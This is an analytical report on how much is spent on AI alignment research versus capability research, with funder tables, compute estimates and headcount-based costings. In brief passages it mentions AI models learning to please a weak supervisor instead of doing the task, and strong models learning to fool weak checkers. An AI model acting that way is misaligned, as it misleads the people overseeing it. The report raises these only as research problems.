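# How Much to Spend on Alignment Research, and How Many Approaches to Fund

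## What is being divided, and who divides it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. It matters most for the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build, because those models now carry out long tasks with little supervision and help build their successors. Alignment research and research that makes models more capable both need people, money and computing power ("compute"), and they draw on largely the same people and machines.

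Anyone who funds alignment research has to decide how much to spend on safety and how much on capability, and whether to concentrate the safety budget on the approach most experts favour or spread it over many uncertain ones. A company can get one of these decisions right and the other wrong. It might spend generously on a single method that turns out not to work, or divide a tiny sum among twenty good ideas and finish none of them.

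### Alignment, safety and capability research

A funder who wants to count alignment or safety research needs to distinguish the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. *Alignment research* studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, a team might train a model on a weak supervisor's ratings, then check whether the model has learned to do the task well or merely to please the supervisor.

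*Safety research* is the wider category. It includes alignment research, evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour), robustness (keeping a model's behaviour stable under odd or hostile inputs), the prevention of misuse, and related technical work. A filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon is safety research but not alignment research, because the bad intentions are the user's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic's prospectus for its share listing classes cyberattacks and biological weapons as misuse, which the company tries to block with guardrails and restricted access, and lists separately the unintended results of letting AI systems act on their own.

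*Capability research* is research and training meant to improve what AI systems can do. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 examples that Meta used in its Llama 3 model or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. All were improvements to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Such innovations reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The developer can then save the money or train a better model for the same amount.

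Some research is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Alignment researchers worked on the technique to convey intentions that nobody can write down as rules, but it also helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that customers would pay for. *Capability spillover* is the extent to which safety research also makes models more capable.

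A model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), suggests that it matters how such work is classified. In the model, a regulator must set how a company divides its compute before knowing how safety research works. Gan measures the penalty for not knowing as the worst-case increase in the probability of catastrophe. In the main case, finding out whether safety work also advances capability removes that penalty, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive does not reduce it at all. This is because this spillover into capability changes how burdensome a rule is, and therefore which rules are feasible for the regulator. These results come from an assumed scenario with thirteen variants, so they show the structure of the problem more than its size.

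The most careful attempt to define capability research comes from people who want to limit it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would slow AI progress if a law or voluntary commitment capped the compute it covers, that would still work if companies relabeled their projects, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three conditions, but they want a narrower definition, partly so that companies can still spend their remaining compute on safety. They count doubtful cases as capability work and ignore activities that use very little compute.

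That suits a cap but not a census of safety work, because the doubtful cases all count as capability research and much theoretical alignment research uses so little compute that it would hardly register. A company that labels its own projects and wants credit for caring about safety has reason to count the doubtful cases as safety work instead. Readers of any safety figure therefore need to know who classified the work and for what purpose.

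### Three uses for the same chips

Gan divides the compute of a frontier company, meaning one of those that build the most capable models, among three uses. Serving customers is *inference*: running a trained model so that it answers questions, writes code or does other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. If *x*, *s* and *i* stand for the shares of compute going to capability research, safety research and customers, then

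*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and one more percentage point for safety has to come from customers or from capability research.

The effect of that point depends on where it comes from. If it is taken from serving customers, they get less service, and new capabilities arrive when they would have anyway. If it is taken from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability but also exposes the world for longer to the dangers of each level along the way. A company that announces a larger safety share therefore reveals little about its pace unless it also says where the compute came from.

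Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training GPT-5 at the scale OpenAI's earlier releases had led people to expect would probably have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told the outlet that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. A safety team's experiments would have had to wait for chips along with the others.

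A company can buy more chips over a few years, but it has little room to do so within a given quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that short-term compute usually costs more per unit when demand exceeds supply. The company also told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has. Safety research therefore competes for chip time with paying customers as well as capability teams.

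But the chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Gan points out that Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but warns in the same filing that changing needs could leave it with leased infrastructure poorly suited to the work. Hardware set up for training, for example, may work poorly for serving customers. Some computing also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three uses. When companies run their own models to write research code or monitor other models, this is technically inference, but it serves no customer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all the compute it uses, label each workload by type (research and development, external inference, internal inference, monitoring), and only then sort the entries into capability and everything else. Outsiders currently have no such log, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic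 does not disclose how it decides the split.

### Who decides

AI companies hold the compute and control access to the models. Anyone who wants to try an alignment method on the most capable unreleased system needs the developer's permission. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study how fast the company's research was moving. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, which money alone would not have bought. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside the frontier companies. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

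Within a company, a handful of people may make the final decision. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's founders collectively hold one voting share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who are to form a majority of the board, but the founders can overrule it if employees side with them. thezvi regards the trust as a sound governance body but not as a safety body. If that is right, the share of resources Anthropic spends on safety depends mainly on what its founders think it should be.

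Foundations and individual donors mostly hold money. They can pay salaries at nonprofits and universities, train new researchers, and rent compute for experiments on released models. That covers a good deal of theory and small-scale testing, but they can't decide how a company divides its compute or run experiments on a model its developer keeps private.

Governments also fund grants and run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Unlike other funders, they have the power to change what companies find worthwhile. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If that work crossed a threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move compute and talent out of it, either into serving customers and building applications or into research that makes further automation safer. The United States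 has so far asked for less. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Gan observes that it does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

### Dollars, compute and staff

The relative size of a company's safety effort depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and 100,000 research chips, each costing $20,000 a year. If safety work occupies 200 of the researchers and 5,000 of the chips, it accounts for 20% of the researchers, 5% of the chips, and 10% of their combined cost.

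| Unit | Safety research | All research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 people | 1,000 people | 20% |
| Compute | 5,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 5% |
| Dollars | $300 million | $3 billion | 10% |

All three percentages are correct, and they describe the same company. They differ because a capability researcher in this example uses far more chips than a safety researcher does, and the same appears to be true at real companies. When Anthropic began publishing how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) both repeated this caveat, and IT之家 concluded that a compute share cannot represent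 the whole of a company's safety effort. Similarly, a share of staff can make safety look well supplied at a company even when its safety researchers cannot get enough chips.

Each unit has drawbacks. Dollars let an analyst add salaries to chips, but the price of compute varies with the contract, so spending can rise without any more computing getting done. Chip-hours avoid prices, but a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, which is why Dean and Larsen weight the types before adding them up. Headcount used to be the simplest of the three, but now that AI agents do research, it leaves out almost all of their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration in which nine agents worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute, and closed 97% of the performance gap that the task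 measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

A share of compute should also be reported with its total. Suppose the invented company runs another 100,000 chips to serve customers. Its 5,000 safety chips are still 5% of research compute, but only 2.5% of all its compute. This distinction can easily get lost in news reports. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gave Anthropic's figures with their totals. One percentage was a share of the compute used for AI research and development, and the other was a share of the AI-driven part of that research. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merged the same two percentages into a range and called it a share of the company's "computing resources". Since Anthropic also uses compute to serve customers, that wording makes the safety share look larger than the one the company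 reported. The story also described the work as "safety monitoring", but the category covers alignment, evaluation, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

"All compute" has more than one meaning. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that a large part of the world's AI computing lies outside the frontier companies. The same amount of safety compute could therefore be a sizable fraction of one company's research compute but a tiny fraction of the world's supply.

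### Approaches as a portfolio

Choosing which mix of alignment research to fund is similar to choosing investments. In this report, an *approach* is a line of research that rests on its own assumptions about how to achieve alignment, and a *portfolio* is the set of approaches that a funder backs at the same time. The funder judges the portfolio by what it yields as a whole, so a project that fails may still have been a sensible part of it.

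*Variance* measures how widely an approach's possible results spread around their average. Two approaches can have the same average value even though one reliably brings a modest improvement and the other nearly always fails but very occasionally solves a large part of the problem. The second is a *high-variance approach*. A *consensus direction* is an approach that most experts or large funders already rate as promising, and it can have high or low variance.

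The appeal of high-variance research depends on how alignment might succeed. If one working method would be enough, the best result in the portfolio matters more than the average, and a funder can tolerate many failures. If safety comes instead from combining partial methods, each catching some of what the others miss, steady modest gains are worth more. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth, and this disagreement explains much of the argument over how widely to spread money.

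*Correlation* is the tendency of results to move together. Ten teams might each build a different system in which a trusted weaker model checks the work of a stronger one. If strong models learn to fool weak checkers, all ten may fail at once, so a funder backing them has made something closer to one bet than ten. Adding a team that tries to prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits would bring in a different assumption. Even then, the bets would not be fully independent, since a sudden jump in AI capabilities could cut short every slow research programme.

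No single funder controls the whole portfolio. A foundation that backs what it considers the ten best ideas may duplicate work that companies already pay for, and a company has little reason to fund a method it could not use on its own models. Only the companies, and outsiders they let in, can pursue an approach that needs experiments on unreleased frontier models, however much a donor wants to fund it.

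## Counting the money that goes to alignment research

No organisation publishes a yearly total for spending on alignment research, so it has to be estimated. For spending outside the AI companies, one can either add up what funders give or multiply the number of researchers by the cost of each. These methods use different records and are prone to different errors, so it helps to use both. Neither separates alignment from other safety research very well, and most of the figures below are for technical safety research as a whole.

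Rough estimates put AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019, though the 2019 figure covers only donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. Academic funding, mostly from the US National Science Foundation, added roughly $11 million, for a total of about $90 million. Safety teams inside AI companies cost perhaps another $32 million.

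### Adding up the grants

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and is still the largest funder by far. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academics. The other funds in the table are small, and several pass on money from the larger ones.

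| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Public grant lists; foundation's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Staff statement; first half of 2026, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from grants so far and total planned giving |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Past giving; plan in a job advertisement |
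| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Published grants; midpoint of its plan |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | New fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Announced programme; estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | $10M | $30M raised over three years, averaged |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Past giving; first half of 2026, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | Plan to expand a $400,000 programme tenfold |
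| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | $3M | Estimate; no recent payout report |
| **Total** | **$554M** | **$1,793M** | |

Two of the small figures don't clearly belong to either year. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has reported what it raised but not what it paid out, and the Long-Term Future Fund's $3 million is a guess made while the fund is in transition. Both amounts appear in both columns of the table. Leaving them out would lower the totals only slightly, to $541 million and $1.78 billion.

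The large figures matter much more. The $400 million for Coefficient comes from public lists for two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own figure is lower. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Using the foundation's figure lowers the 2025 total to $505 million.

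Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the foundation's total for 2025 at over $1 billion, but that covers all its causes, including malaria vaccines, housing policy and farm animal welfare. The $1 billion expected in 2026 is a separate figure, for AI alone.

The 2026 figure for Longview is an extrapolation. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, an increase of $177 million, and the extrapolation is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain, because it is based on $130 million in grants announced so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes.

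Most of that billion may be unrelated to safety. "AI resilience" is one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial priorities, and under it the foundation funds biosecurity, cybersecurity and work on how AI affects young people, as well as the safety of AI models. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore how AI could help their communities. An earlier community fund of the same size dates from 2025, which explains how the foundation could give money away that year and still have a zero in the table.

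### Money counted twice

When one funder gives to another, the same dollar can appear in two rows of the table. Coefficient has given money to BlueDot Impact, which makes its own small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons starts with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the table already includes all three, either directly or through their foundations.

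Nobody has published enough to trace each of these transfers. But even if every dollar the five small funds hand out came from a larger funder in the table, double counting would add only $19 million to the 2025 total and $43 million to the 2026 total, less than 4% of either.

Double counting becomes a bigger problem if an analyst adds recipients' announcements to funders' totals. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced over $30 million of commitments for 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters, so most or all of that money is probably in the table already. Similarly, Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million for the National Science Foundation's safety programme, so adding the whole programme to Open Philanthropy's grants would count that $5 million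 twice.

### Separating research from everything else

The total depends much more on how alignment research is defined than on double counting. Coefficient's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million, across more than 200 grants, in 2025. The foundation's AI safety giving as a whole was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, so technical research made up about 27% of it in the first year and 45% in the second. The rest, which many people would also call safety funding, went to other work.

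Some of the rest goes to policy work. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces a grant record of $11.5 million over two years from Coefficient's AI fund to a think tank that studies AI policy, standards and international governance. Other grants are harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* includes a record of $28.7 million over three years for a research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. The record doesn't state how much each receives, so an analyst could count the whole grant as research or guess at a split.

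The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures need a similar correction. The fund allocated roughly $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI. That estimate is the midpoint of two bounds. The lower bound, $28 million, counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and the upper bound, just under $31 million, also counts organisations that do some AI work. Neither bound separates research from policy, and Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, as well as technical work.

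Some money does not belong in the total. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for "emerging technology and security", covering AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Its priorities are protecting power grids and hospitals, reducing security risks, and supporting global governance. Under a broad definition of AI safety, this programme could add $20 million a year to the total without adding any alignment research.

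Longview and Macroscopic don't publish how much of their funding goes to technical research and how much to other work. Together with the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they gave about $119 million in 2025. If 45% of that went to technical research, as at Coefficient, the technical share was about $53 million. Adding Coefficient's $157 million and the $10 million from Schmidt Sciences brings the total to about $220 million.

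The 45% technical share for those three funders is a guess, so the estimate should cover a range of values. With a share of 25%, the total falls to just under $200 million. With 75%, and with the small funds' $19 million counted as new money, it rises to about $270 million. The range is fairly narrow because most of the total is Coefficient's $157 million, which is a reported figure.

### Counting people instead

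The second method starts from the number of staff. A count from September 2025 found 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety work, with about 620 full-time equivalents (two half-time staff count as one). That is about twice the 2022 estimate of 300. About 500 more worked on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical areas of safety, so the technical share of staff was about 55%. This gives some support to the 45% above as a rough guide.

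The 620 includes 90 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who don't belong in an estimate of spending outside the companies. It also includes one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. Removing the company staff and one of the Apart entries leaves 490 to 520 people, or about 500.

The count has larger uncertainties. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked there. This method would miss many academics who study safety without belonging to a group with "safety" in its name, and critics of the count said it also missed Chinese research institutes. The count also includes some people at safety organisations who don't do safety research, but the critics expected the omissions to be the larger error.

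The cost per person includes payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and compute as well as salary. In past tax returns, total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known mainly for theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on models. If total expenses are twice wages, a researcher paid $150,000 costs $300,000 a year. A doctoral student costs less and an experienced engineer with a large compute budget costs more, so a range of $200,000 to $500,000 seems reasonable.

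Coefficient's three-year grant to FAR.AI provides a rough check. It comes to about $9.6 million a year, or around $320,000 per researcher if FAR.AI expands to 30, the minimum it plans. The grant also pays for fellows and governance staff, which raises the figure, but the figure leaves out other funders' contributions.

500 people × $300,000 = $150 million

The lower and upper costs give a range of $100 million to $250 million. This method already counts some people whom no foundation pays. For example, it includes about 10 people at Conjecture, an AI safety company that raised $25 million from venture capitalists.

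### Government money

Government spending is hard to include in the total because little of it is labelled as alignment research. In 2022 the UK announced £117 million to train doctoral students in AI, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one priority among several. Counting the whole programme would add more than the philanthropic total for some earlier years, though nearly all of the programme's money would pay for ordinary AI research.

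Two items are easier to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 50 technical staff in the 2025 count. At the costs assumed above, they would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, which no foundation's grant list includes. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme that started in July 2025 with over £15 million and now has £27 million, according to UK AISI. It would be wrong to add the full £27 million to each year's total, because the figure is cumulative and because some of the money comes from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

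Government spending adds $10 million to $45 million to the first method's estimate, allowing up to $20 million a year for the Alignment Project. This brings the estimate for 2025 to between $210 million and $315 million. The second method's estimate doesn't change, because its headcount already includes the institute's staff.

### Why the two methods disagree

The grant total for 2025 has a midpoint of around $245 million, compared with $150 million estimated from the headcount. Academics missing from the headcount could explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from timing, because funders report what they commit in a year and recipients may spend that money over several years.

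Suppose that all of Coefficient's technical grants last two years and that it makes them evenly through the year. On average, recipients would spend a quarter of the money in the year of the grant, half in the next year, and a quarter in the year after that. Applied to the technical team's figures, this gives

¼ × $157 million + ½ × $46 million ≈ $62 million

for 2025, plus a few million left over from 2023. The foundation committed $157 million that year, so this alone would account for a gap of around $90 million between the two methods. Actual grants vary in length, and shorter ones would leave more of the gap unexplained.

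Timing matters even more in 2026 because Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio in August alone, which leaves recipients only a few months of the year to spend it. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving. A new organisation has to hire people before it can spend that much on research.

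Expected grants may also arrive late or not at all. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that for each grant investigator the foundation doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Forecasts can be too low as well. In March 2026 Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by autumn it expected that giving to nearly triple.

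Even a grant that has been paid out may not fund research. The FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

### What Anthropic's planned fund would add

A much larger source of money may be coming. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, the first 5% would be worth about $48 billion, or 27 times the total of the table's 2026 column.

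None of this is earmarked for safety. Anthropic keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because it says the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for things that don't fit there, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. The company's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, to which it has already committed $200 million, as The National also reports. Anthropic rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but its announcement doesn't exclude grants for alignment research.

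The amount available each year is also unknown. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company has not said who will be eligible, when the money will go out, or whether the fund's stake is capped. The fund will be a wholly owned company rather than an independent charity, so its governance matters a great deal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic will give details of the governance in the coming months. Until it does, the right entry for the fund in a 2026 count is zero.

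Donations from Anthropic's co-founders and employees may matter more to alignment funding than the company's new fund. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and the company matches donations by employees. The Straits Times reports that these commitments and the fund together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. Individual donors can decide whether to support alignment research, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible increase in philanthropic money by helping research organisations grow before it arrives. However, Anthropic has not yet listed its shares, and the pledges are still far from paying researchers' salaries.

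### A range for 2025 and 2026

The technical part of the 2026 total has to be estimated from assumptions. If Coefficient commits $1 billion and again puts 45% into technical research, that research will get $450 million. This is plausible because Coefficient has already named $240 million in grants to Redwood, Resolution and a $10 million institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Applying the same 45% to funding from Longview, Macroscopic and the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund adds a little over $210 million. Adding a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's expected funding and all of Schmidt's brings the total to about $750 million before government money.

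A cautious estimate is about $0.5 billion, including government money, if Coefficient's technical share falls to 35%, 25% of the other general funders' money goes to research, and Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give nothing beyond what they have already reported. A generous estimate is about $1.2 billion, using 60% for Coefficient, 50% for the OpenAI Foundation and 75% for the other general funders.

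Spending in 2026 will be much lower. Recipients will spend roughly $300 million of the money committed in 2025 and 2026 if the 2026 grants last two years, and closer to $500 million if they last one. The headcount method gives a lower figure. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, which would bring the 500 people outside the companies to about 600 in 2026. If each still costs $300,000, the total would be $180 million. The cost per person is probably rising, though, because Coefficient is encouraging the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries and buy more compute.

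| Technical safety research outside AI companies | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Committed during the year | $210M–$315M | $0.5B–$1.2B |
| Spent during the year | $100M–$250M | $200M–$500M |

The second row is the right one to compare with what AI companies spend in a year, but it includes more than alignment research. About a fifth of the people in the 2025 count worked at organisations that mainly test models for dangerous behaviour or work on AI security. Subtracting a fifth leaves $80 million to $200 million for alignment research in 2025 and $160 million to $400 million in 2026. These figures are probably still somewhat high, because the largest category in the count mixes alignment with robustness and other safety work.

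## Counting frontier compute and working out the ratio

Published ratios of AI spending to safety spending range from about 100:1 to about 10,000:1. Much of the difference comes from what analysts count as AI spending. The narrowest measure is the cost of the final training runs that produce released models. Broader measures include all of a company's research compute, all the compute it uses for any purpose, or all the compute used by the leading companies together. The broadest is what large technology firms spend on building data centres. Companies seldom publish these figures, so most are estimates, many of them by Epoch AI.

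### Final training runs and research compute

When people quote what a model cost to train, they usually mean the final run. Before that run, a company pays for experiments at various sizes, generates artificial training data, and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million (9.6%) went to the final runs of released models.

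One company in one year might be unusual, so they looked for others. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed what they spent on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in each run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

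Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ operations on chips that are rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, achieve 25% utilisation and rent for $2.25 an hour each. The run takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $25 million. Denain and Wu mostly let utilisation vary between 15% and 35% and the hourly price per chip between $1.50 and $3.00. At the extremes, the same run would cost $12 million or $56 million, so the cost of even a well-documented run is uncertain.

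They then compared each company's research spending with the models it released about three months later, because a company pays for research before the model comes out. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is slightly too low because the research spending still includes the experiments behind those models.

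These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs. The tenth of OpenAI's research budget that went to final runs therefore probably bought more than a tenth of the operations. Even so, comparing safety grants with the headline cost of training a model leaves out most of what the developer spent on creating it.

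### All the compute of one company

OpenAI has disclosed how much power its data centres could draw at the end of each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed.

An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 1.3 million of them. But OpenAI had also been adding newer chips such as the GB200, which has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s and draws roughly 2,090 watts. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, which raises the estimate to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

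| Year | Power at year-end | H100-equivalents at year-end | Reported cloud spending during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6.8B |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | $16.3B |

In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew 2.4-fold in dollars, about threefold in power and more than fourfold in chips. The dollar figure is lower partly because it covers the whole year, including months when OpenAI had far fewer chips. Newer chips also perform more computation per dollar and per watt. As a check, Epoch AI converted the cloud bill into chips at market prices and got 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. For 2024 the same check gave about 506,000, well above the 386,000 in the table, though the uncertainty interval was wide.

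The ratio of frontier compute to safety funding has to be in dollars, because funders report grants in dollars. The gap in computing power can grow even while this ratio stays constant, because a safety nonprofit spends much of its money on salaries, which don't get cheaper as chips improve.

Research took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that spending in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and serving customers, which puts research at about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion. OpenAI's spending on research compute therefore grew by about 60%, while its total compute spending more than doubled.

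It is also unclear which compute to count as a company's own. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them. Epoch AI leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for it and couldn't move it to research. Including it might raise the total by as much as a quarter. Anthropic does pay for the compute when Amazon or Google sells access to its Claude models, so Anthropic's total includes it. That compute was roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025.

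### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's share offering has given outsiders better figures than they usually get. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Epoch AI had been using a press report of $6.8 billion, which was only 7% too low. That small error is mildly reassuring about the OpenAI figures, which still come from press reports.

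According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks the amounts down.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
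|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02B | $2.38B |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12B | $0.64B |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20B | $5.93B |
| All | $2.33B | $8.95B |

The $2.38 billion is the "cost of revenue", the accounting line for the cost of serving paying customers. It is 27% of the total, so Gan concludes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. For all of 2025, that share was at least 62%, or about $4.5 billion.

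The 73% includes free use of Claude and Anthropic's own use of its models, so it isn't a research share. Subtracting the highest estimate for free users leaves about 66%, and an unknown part of that is internal use. In Gan's model, capability research becomes the cheaper source of extra safety compute once it uses more than about 64% of the total. If as little as $200 million of the $5.93 billion went to internal use unrelated to research, Anthropic's research share could be below that threshold. Gan acknowledges that the accounts can't rule this out.

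Anthropic's compute spending is growing so fast that an annual figure soon goes out of date. It was $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Some of the latest increase reflects higher prices. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through costlier short-term commitments and named this as a main cause of its operating loss that quarter. The filing may also change, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, is a preliminary prospectus and carries a warning that its information is incomplete.

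### Five companies, then the whole industry

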